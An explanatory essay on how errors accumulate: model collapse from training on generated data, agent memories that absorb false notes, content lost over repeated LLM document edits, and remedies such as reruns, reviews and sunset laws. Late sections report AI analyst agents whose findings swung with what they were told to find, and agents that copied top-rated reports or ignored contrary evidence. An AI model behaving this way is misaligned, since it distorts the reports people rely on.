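Model collapse is the decline of a series of models when each one learns from the previous one's output. Researchers use the term for several kinds of failure, including growing error and shrinking variety. Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, shows how the error grows.

Suppose the bank predicts a firm's monthly sales from ten facts about the firm, and let w stand for the right weights on those facts. The bank fits its first model to real sales records. Because the records are few and noisy, the fitted weights miss w by a random amount, e₁, that averages zero. The bank then uses this model to generate a new batch of records, with as much random scatter as the real ones, and fits a second model to them. The second model's weights miss the first model's by another random amount, e₂. If each batch replaces the last,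 then

weights of model n = w + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Only the first model learns from the real records. Each later model is an unbiased copy of its predecessor, so the models' errors follow a random walk.

Now suppose the bank keeps every batch, and each batch covers firms with the same facts. The first n − 1 batches together would give model n − 1 again. The newest batch alone would give those weights plus eₙ. As it makes up only one nth of the data, it moves the weights by eₙ/n, so

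weights of model n = w + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

Dividing an error by i divides its variance by i². If s is the typical error that one fit adds to a prediction, the variance of the total error is s² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²). The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the typical total error never exceeds about 1.28s.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved this result in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They built on a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that the error grows without limit when each batch replaces the last. They also describe a case in between, where model n learns from n batches' worth of data, all generated by model n − 1. The variance is then s² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which has no upper limit but grows very slowly.

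| Model number | Each batch replaces the last | Replacement by ever larger batches | All batches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | s | s |
| 10 | 3.2s | 1.7s | 1.24s |
| 100 | 10s | 2.3s | 1.28s |
| 10,000 | 100s | 3.1s | 1.28s |

The size of s depends on the scatter of the records (σ), the number of weights (d) and the number of records in a batch (T), with s² = σ²d/(T − d − 1). If sales scatter by $5,000 around the right prediction and the bank fits 10 weights to 1,011 records, s is $500. After 100 models, the typical error would be $5,000 if each new batch replaced the old records and about $640 if the bank kept them all.

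Keeping the data does not bring the model back towards the truth, though. The first error, e₁, stays in the weights in full and accounts for 61 percent of the series' final variance. The first ten errors account for 94 percent. As in Pólya's urn, the process converges, but to a value set largely by early chance. New real records, such as firms' later sales, could correct the error, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues left them out to study a pessimistic case.

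These formulas describe an average over all possible histories, and an average can grow because a few histories go very badly. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Ott (2025) proved what happens in a single history when each batch describes new firms. If the bank keeps all the data, the weights are certain to settle at some limit. If each batch replaces the last and there are at least three weights, their distance from the right weights is certain to grow without bound. With only one or two weights, the weights keep returning close to their starting values, as Pólya's theorem would suggest.

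### How unbiased errors can use up variety

Models that generate data also have to learn how much it varies, and errors in that estimate behave differently because they multiply. Suppose a model learns the average and variance of the bank's loan sizes from 100 loans, then generates 100 loans for the next model to learn from. Each model's variance equals the previous model's variance times a random factor that averages 1. As with the firms that gained or lost 10 percent each period, the median variance therefore falls, here by about 1 percent per model. After 100 models, the standard deviation of loan sizes is typically about 60 percent of what it was.

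Ott proved that, with replacement, the variance is certain to shrink to zero unless the batches grow fast enough, for instance in proportion to the square of the model's number in the series. Once the variance is zero, the estimated average stops changing, because every sample of identical loans has the same average. The final model generates only one loan size, which is probably wrong. So even errors with no bias towards more or less variety can eliminate variety in nearly every run of the process.

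Keeping all the data prevents this too. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) quotes a formula from earlier work, by which batches of 100 would preserve about 98 percent of the original variance on average, however long the series.

Experiments with neural networks mostly agree with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then generated a collection of the same size to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old, the models got steadily worse at predicting text from the original *TinyStories*, and by the eighth round one model's output included the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones, the models got no worse. Replacing the old stories with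 a growing number of new ones slowed the decline without stopping it, as in the regression case.

Results for other kinds of data were less tidy. Models that generate molecular shapes lost most of their quality in the first round of replacement and little after that, which doesn't look like a random walk. Models that generate faces slowly got worse even when the researchers kept all the data, and stopped producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite another group's experiment on a much smaller dataset, in which image quality fell quickly even though earlier data was kept.

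The language models had at most 125 million parameters. Stories generated at a lower randomness setting, which favours common words, made the models worse faster. Part of the damage therefore probably came from a bias towards common words, so the models' decline does not show that their errors were unbiased.

Keeping old data protects much less against bias than against noise. If every fit adds the same bias b, the total bias after n models is b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). This is 5.2b after 100 models and 9.8b after 10,000, and it grows without limit.

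Such a bias can come from quality control. Developers often filter generated data and keep only the examples that look best. Qiao and colleagues analysed a filter that keeps the examples closest to a target, as a hospital or bank might do if it judged generated records against its own limited data. Even when the institution keeps everything that passes the filter, the model's average moves to the target and its variety shrinks to zero. If most of our bank's past borrowers were shops, such a filter would favour generated firms that resemble shops. Each new model would then generate fewer florists, and keeping all its data would not protect the bank from this.

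### An agent that reads its own notes

An agent's notes can preserve an error in a similar way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied an agent that can add notes to its memory but never delete them. In the main experiment, the memory started with ten notes about one figure for an invented company. The researchers made nine of them false by changing one digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight notes at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the memory.

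Five models did this 44 times each. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with more than 51 percent of the notes false, 39 with less than 31 percent false, and only 8 (3.6 percent) in between. If the final shares had been spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, 20.6 percent of runs would have ended in that middle band. The average share across all runs would therefore describe very few of them.

An even spread is a weak baseline, so Chen and colleagues also simulated an agent that gave the false answer with a fixed probability, regardless of what was in its notes. When that probability was 30 percent, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle band. The real models' runs mostly ended outside that band because the models repeated the false figure more often when they retrieved more false notes.

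In 39 runs, a memory that started with nine false notes and one true one ended up mostly true, so a memory can sometimes recover from a bad start without outside help. The models were not simply repeating a random note, because that would have made the memory a Pólya urn, which almost never recovers from such a start. Recovery varied widely between models. Qwen3 8B ended up with mostly false notes in all 44 of its runs, while Gemma 3 27B recovered in all of its first three.

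Larger models did no better overall. In a test of frontier models, 85 percent of runs ended mostly false, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues had predicted that fewer than half of the runs would.

In the test most relevant to zero-mean errors, the researchers planted three different false figures instead of one. Suppose some of an agent's notes put the florist's monthly sales too high and others too low. An agent that averaged its notes would get close to the truth, but one that repeats a single figure keeps that figure's error. In the experiment, the most common false figure appeared in three of the eight retrieved notes at the start and more than five by the end. Whichever false figure the agent happened to copy early displaced the others, so errors that had varied at first became mostly the same.

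The study has three limits that matter here:

- The researchers planted the false notes. The results show how an error spreads through a memory, but not how often agents introduce errors or whether those errors average zero.
- The company was invented, so the models had nothing but the notes to go on. In a further test with 36 real facts from Wikidata, models that retrieved only false notes repeated the false answer 71 percent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 percent for those they knew best. For the invented company they did so nearly every time.
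- The method of retrieval changed the results greatly. When only one of the ten starting notes was false, retrieving notes by similarity to the question instead of at random cut the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points. When nine were false, it raised that share by 7 points.

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect of retrieval to consistency, because a similarity search tends to return the same notes every time. If most of the notes in memory are true, this helps the agent avoid the unlucky draws of notes that start an error spreading.

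### Memories that replace their notes

Many real systems overwrite old notes, which changes the long-run behaviour. Suppose each update makes a correct note wrong with probability a and a wrong note correct with probability c. The share of wrong notes then moves towards

a/(a + c)

This is mean reversion, in which a share r = 1 − a − c of any deviation survives each update. If a is 1 percent and c is 9 percent, the share of wrong notes settles around 10 percent, and half of any deviation from that level is gone after about seven updates.

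Yang and colleagues measured such a steady state in agents whose memories replace entries. Chen and colleagues cite this work and accept that replacing entries is closer to how deployed agents work. In a memory that only adds notes, the original true notes are also kept forever, but new false ones can bury them.

The share of notes that are wrong in the steady state depends on the rate of repair, c. If c were zero, every note would eventually be wrong, however rarely an update introduced an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry about that rate. It examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that caused the failure typically entered 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents or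 tools flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but never removed the error.

This sample includes only failed runs, so it overstates how long errors last, because runs in which the agents fixed their mistake would probably have succeeded. The researchers used a language model, Claude, to analyse the runs. In the runs that people had also labelled, Claude often placed the original error earlier than people had placed the decisive mistake, though the two labels have different definitions. The study shows that agents can carry an error for most of a task despite having contrary evidence, but not how often they do.

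### A document after twenty edits

Repeated editing of a document is the simplest of these loops, because each edit acts directly on the result of the last. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests how well documents survive such editing, using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation.

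In one experiment, researchers asked 19 models to edit a document and then reverse the edit. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back into date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original. Each model made ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and received every instruction in a new session, so an error could carry over only through the document itself. A program then compared the result with the original using rules specific to the field. In a recipe, for example, it accepted a change from 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms but penalized a change to 800 grams.

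The table gives average scores for six of the models, where 100 means that nothing was lost.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25 percent of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50 percent. Python code was the main exception, as 17 of the 19 models kept it practically intact. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept content practically intact in only 11 of the 52 fields. Small early differences between models could become large later. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

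Scores also fell more for longer documents as edits accumulated. For GPT 5.4, every extra 1,000 tokens (word fragments) lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Letting the model edit files with tools and code, instead of writing out the whole document again, lowered its final score from 71.5 to 68.3. Laban and colleagues used only a basic set of tools, so a better-designed system might do better.

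These scores are probably out of date. The version of GPT 5.4 in the test dates from March 2026, and the scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months before that. No DELEGATE-52 scores for later models appear to be public. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the work as a controlled evaluation of how well information survives, part of a wider effort to understand why models that do well on benchmarks can still struggle with some real tasks.

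*DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark, measures whether agents complete document tasks, not how much content they lose over many edits, but its results suggest why some documents are fragile. Agents did best on Excel files when a task needed a single operation, but worst on them in the hardest workflows. Difficulty depended on how closely the parts of a file were linked as well as on the number of operations. In a spreadsheet, for instance, one damaged formula can make many other cells wrong.

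### Why balanced errors still move a document away from its original

In DELEGATE-52, weaker models mostly deleted content, which is damage in one direction, so the deletions cannot cancel each other. The best models mostly kept the content but made it wrong, and those errors can be in either direction. For example, a price might become too high or too low.

Even so, a price that is too high on one page does not make up for a price that is too low on another. A file might mark 1,000 of the bank's customers as prompt or late payers, 500 of each. Suppose each edit accidentally switches the mark of one customer, chosen at random, so the errors favour neither mark. After 100 edits, the number of customers marked as late is typically wrong by about 9, but about 91 customers have the wrong mark. After 1,000 edits, those two figures are typically about 16 and 432.

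Nearly all early switches do damage because nearly all the marks are still right. A later switch can hit a mark that is already wrong and repair it by accident. Accidental repair is much less likely when an entry has many possible values, as a price or a date does.

A model might also correct an error because it looks implausible, such as 800 grams of butter in a small cake. But without the original recipe, it can only move the figure towards what is usual in such recipes. That would introduce an error wherever the original was unusual, and these errors would tend to make documents more alike.

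### Why the scores do not test the square-root law

The number of wrong marks in the customer file grows almost in proportion to the number of edits at first, then levels off near 500. The errors are independent and balanced, but their number never follows the square-root law, because that law applies to the sum of signed errors, in which positive and negative errors can offset each other. Every departure from the original lowers a similarity score, which cannot fall below zero.

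The DELEGATE-52 results do not fit a square-root curve either. On such a curve, ten times as many edits would multiply the loss by about 3.2. GPT 5.4's loss rose by a factor of 5 between 2 and 20 edits, from 5.7 to 28.5 points. In a separate test of up to 100 edits, it rose by a factor of 2 between 10 and 100 edits, from 20.3 to 41.3 points. No model's loss levelled off in that longer test. The scores don't show whether a loss that grows more slowly over time does so because errors partly cancel, because the most fragile documents have already broken, or because there is less left to lose.

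The average curve also doesn't show that about 80 percent of the total loss came from round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points at once. After 20 edits, 55 percent of GPT 5.4's runs included at least one such failure. An average loss of 28.5 points therefore combines documents in fairly good condition with others that are badly damaged.

A direct test would need a quantity that can err in either direction and has no nearby limit, such as the total of a ledger. Researchers could start hundreds of runs from the same ledger and record the signed error in the total after every edit. If the errors introduced by each edit were independent and averaged zero, the spread of the total error across runs would double each time the number of edits quadrupled. If the errors tended in one direction, the average total error would also move away from zero.

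## How can accumulated error be detected and limited?

Researchers who can restart a ledger hundreds of times can measure the spread of its error directly. The bank's auditor has only one town's history to examine, and a random walk can easily look like a trend.

Accumulated random error can look like a trend. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, showed that a straight line accounts for about 44 percent of the variation in a typical random walk with no trend, however long the record is. Standard tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one in such data.

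Two unrelated walks can also look connected. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and tested every pair for a relationship. The test should have given a false positive 5 percent of the time, but it gave one about three-quarters of the time. When they used five unrelated walks to explain a sixth, the test found a relationship in 96 percent of simulations. An auditor who compared the error in the town's capital with five other drifting series, such as house prices and population, would probably find a relationship even if there was none.

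Longer records don't solve this, because each value of a random walk contains all the steps before it. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, quote a standard deviation of about 0.49 for the correlation between two long independent walks, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also studied distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. It averaged 0.50 across 2,000 pairs of independent 5,000-step walks, compared with 0.025 between the individual steps of the same walks.

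Granger and Newbold therefore recommended comparing changes as well as levels. When they compared changes, their test wrongly found a link in only 8 percent of pairs. They also cite a study of the UK from 1947 to 1962 in which two economic series seemed to explain 99 percent of the variation in consumption, but explained essentially none of the variation in its yearly changes. The bank's auditor should likewise check the error added each month as well as the running total.

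Such comparisons are also safer when each series is pulled back towards the right level. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that correlation cannot test whether two random walks are independent, but behaves normally for mean-reverting series. If two unrelated stocks each keep 90 percent of their deviation from one month to the next, a formula that Granger and Newbold quote gives their correlation a standard deviation of about 0.28 after ten years and 0.09 after a hundred.

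### How many decisions does it take to find a bias?

The average of n independent errors has a standard error of s/√n. A bias of b is therefore two standard errors from zero when

n = (2s/b)²

A bias of 10 percent of s equals two standard errors after 400 decisions, and the bank's bias of 1 percent of s does so after the 40,000 mentioned earlier. Even then, the auditor would miss the bias about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below two standard errors as above. Detecting the bank's bias four times out of five would take about 80,000 decisions.

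If all of these decisions come from one version of the model, the auditor can estimate that version's average error but can't tell whether the next version will share it. Estimating a bias common to all versions requires many versions as well as many decisions.

The auditor also needs the right answer in every case. At $300 per full review, 40,000 reviews would cost $12 million. A bias of $10 per decision would have cost the town only $400,000 over the same decisions.

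### Running the same case again

AI makes part of this problem easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, so a loan officer cannot judge the same case afresh. But a bank can give a model the same application many times. If the model scores the florist 81, 86 and 82 when the right score is 78, the differences between runs are noise. The average error of 5 points estimates the quirk, and more runs make the estimate more precise. The auditor can then change the wording or the order of the facts to find out what triggers the quirk.

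Rerunning the AI takes little effort compared with a full review, and it can reduce the number of reviews needed. If noise between runs made up 99 percent of the variance of the bank's errors, running each reviewed application 100 times would cut the number of reviews from 40,000 to about 800. The reduction is much smaller if most errors repeat from run to run. In the coding tests of *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, noise between runs made up at most about 41 percent of the variance. At that share, the auditor would still need about 24,000 reviews even with unlimited reruns.

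Reruns are especially useful for comparing two models, because both can judge the same cases. On a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates that the scores of two models tested on separate problems would have to differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. Using the same problems and averaging over repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. A bank could run such a test on old applications before installing a new version of its model.

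Many runs can also show that apparent noise comes from a few repeatable choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents independently estimate six trends from the same stock market data. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but 95 percent of the variance came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points. Each of the two model families also consistently favored particular measures, so more runs of one model would have reproduced its preferences instead of averaging them out.

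Rerunning a model may show that the plumber would have got the loan in seven runs out of ten, but not what the plumber would have done with the money or how competitors would have reacted. To measure those effects, the bank could randomly approve or reject applicants close to the cutoff and follow both groups for several years.

### What does each remedy change?

Suppose each of the bank's errors combines $1,000 of independent noise with a $100 error that a model repeats in all its decisions. The table compares ways to limit the total error, assuming that different models' repeated errors are independent and average zero.

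| Remedy | What it changes | Spread of the total after 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $1.0 million |
| Average four runs for each application | Halves the noise | $1.0 million |
| Divide the applications among five models | Lets repeated errors partly cancel | $458,000 |
| Average all five models for each application | Reduces both parts | $449,000 |
| Let each error expire after 1,000 further decisions | Removes old errors | $105,000 |
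| Correct the total exactly every 1,000 decisions | Removes all errors so far | At most $105,000 |

Averaging four runs barely helps here, because most of the accumulated error comes from errors that the model repeats in every run. If the error were only noise, averaging would halve the spread of the total, from $100,000 to $50,000, and it would take four times as many decisions to reach a given spread.

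Using several models helps only with errors they do not share. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared two AI agents with human research teams on the same data. The agents' estimates mostly agreed with the teams', but for one outcome, a combined scale of social policy attitudes, both agents differed from the teams in the same direction. Dividing the work between the two agents would not have removed that error.

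The models should also finish their judgements before they see one another's. In Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 AI agents, written reviews by other agents left the range of estimates almost unchanged. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, the range narrowed sharply, mostly because they imitated those reports. An average taken after that would mainly reflect the five reports, and the agents' agreement would be weak evidence that the average was right.

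### How often should a review happen?

Where errors would not fade on their own, expiry and review both restore a pull towards the right level. Expiry works even if nobody knows what that level is, while a review requires someone to estimate it, and the estimate will have its own errors.

Suppose each step adds an independent error with a variance of 1, and every 100 steps a review replaces the accumulated value with a fresh estimate whose error has a variance of 25. The error variance then rises from 25 just after a review to 125 just before the next, so the standard deviation moves between 5 and about 11. Without reviews, the standard deviation would reach about 32 after 1,000 steps and keep growing. Reviews also limit how much bias accumulates. A bias of 0.1 per step would add 10 between reviews, but 100 over 1,000 steps without them.

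When reviews are more frequent, each one should move the stock a smaller part of the way to the new estimate. With a review every ten steps, replacing the stock with the new estimate each time would keep the variance between 25 and 35. Moving it only about 46 percent of the way would keep the variance between about 12 and 22, because the stock would then combine information from many reviews.

This works only if the reviews' errors are independent of the stock's errors and of one another. If the bank used its lending model to review past decisions, the model would probably repeat its earlier errors and approve the results. An anchor has to come from outside the loop, for example from firms' audited accounts or a full human review of randomly chosen applications.

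An internal check can fail badly, as it did in the memory experiment by Chen and colleagues. They added a filter that compared each new note with the majority of notes already in the agent's memory. The filter helped or did no harm when the memory started out mostly true, but when it started out mostly false, the filter rejected true notes, and about 99 percent of the memory ended up false with every model.

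### Should corrections come early or late?

Chen and colleagues also tested when to make a limited number of corrections. They replaced some of an agent's 150 new notes with true ones, either at the start, at even intervals or at the end. The table shows the share of runs that ended mostly false, which was 47 percent without corrections.

| True notes added | At the start | Evenly spaced | At the end |
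|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Five early corrections did better than 45 late ones. Each memory began with nine false notes and one true one, so adding 15 true notes at once would cut the false share from 90 to 36 percent. Adding the same 15 to a memory of 145 notes would cut the false share by only about a tenth of its value. Late corrections also leave in place the false notes the agent has already copied.

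Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so a single run changes it by about 7 percentage points. With 15 corrections, the early schedule lowered the rate by 27 points, short of the 33-point threshold Chen and colleagues had set in advance. The rate without corrections was also unusually low in this small sample, compared with 79 percent in their main experiment. The order of the three schedules is more reliable than the size of the differences, because it held when Chen and colleagues ran each schedule 220 times.

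Early correction has this advantage because errors in the memory reinforce themselves. In a plain random walk, the best time for a single exact correction depends on the aim. A correction at the last step leaves no error at the end, but if the error matters throughout, the best time is halfway. With steps of variance 1 over 100 steps, a halfway correction lowers the average variance from about 50 to 25.

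### Do expiry dates and scheduled reviews work in practice?

Sunset clauses, which can apply to agencies as well as laws, are the most common real-world attempt to build in such a pull. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws studied in Israel did expire, despite a common worry that legislatures will renew everything. Temporary laws had also become more common, rising from 3.5 percent of all laws in the first parliament to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth. However, the findings challenged the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation.

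Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in the United States in 1976. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by Ryan Quandt, summarises his study with Tanner Jones of about 60 years of data from US states. Adopting a sunset law was associated with an average rise of about 27 percent in output per person within ten years. An effect that large is hard to believe, and it shrank meaningfully when Jones and Quandt excluded states without a good match for comparison. Some groups of states showed losses. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the study distinguishes laws that make agencies expire from those that make individual rules expire. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, which advocates sunset laws.

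The gains tended to taper off about five years after adoption. Quandt suggests that the first reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies and programmes, and that agencies then learned how to survive and the process became routine. Several states repealed their laws or replaced them with softer audits. A review that nobody expects to change anything leaves r, the share of a deviation that survives, close to 1.

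Other evidence is mixed. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared the 50 US states and found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more effectively than other kinds of review. A survey of international experience by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung found only limited effects on regulatory burdens so far, and little empirical research. In Texas, where a commission reviews state agencies, the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports savings of $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission.

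None of these results shows whether reviews correct accidental errors. An accidental error is as likely to make a rule too weak as too strong, so a good review would sometimes add regulation or spending. Counting rules removed or dollars saved would record those additions as failures. Few governments have checked whether their reviews work. According to the OECD, only five EU member states had assessed their systems for evaluating existing regulations.

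### What do corrections cost?

A review can add bias as well as noise. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Clauses Lead to Political Power Plays, but Some Good Government* argues that legislatures use sunset reviews mainly to stop agencies from becoming too close to the governor. Reviews by AI can have a similar problem. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run almost 5,000 analyses across three datasets, testing one hypothesis per dataset. Some agents were told the hypothesis was implausible, while others were strongly encouraged to find support for it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Filtering out invalid analyses did not remove the effect. A bank that wrote the instructions for its own AI audit could therefore influence the result without falsifying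 any data.

Automatic expiry can also remove good rules by neglect. In the last weeks of the first Trump administration, the US health department issued a rule that would have applied to thousands of its regulations. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* explains that the department would have had to assess most of them every ten years. If it missed the deadline, those with significant effects on small businesses would have expired, even if they were useful.

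People rely on rules when they plan, so frequent revision makes rules less useful even if it makes them more accurate. In the example with a review every 100 steps, each review typically moves the stock by about 12, and would typically move even a stock that was exactly right by 5. A court or a bank can reduce this disruption by changing a rule only when a review finds a large error, or by applying the change only to future cases. Both options leave some errors in place for longer.

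A reset can also erase differences that people have earned. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for borrowers' true creditworthiness and 5 points for the accumulated error in their records. If the bank wiped every record and treated all borrowers as average, the typical error would double to 10 points, and the florist would lose the benefit of years of on-time payments. Moving each record a fifth of the way towards the average would reduce the typical error slightly, to about 4.5 points. To do much better, the bank would need new evidence about each borrower.
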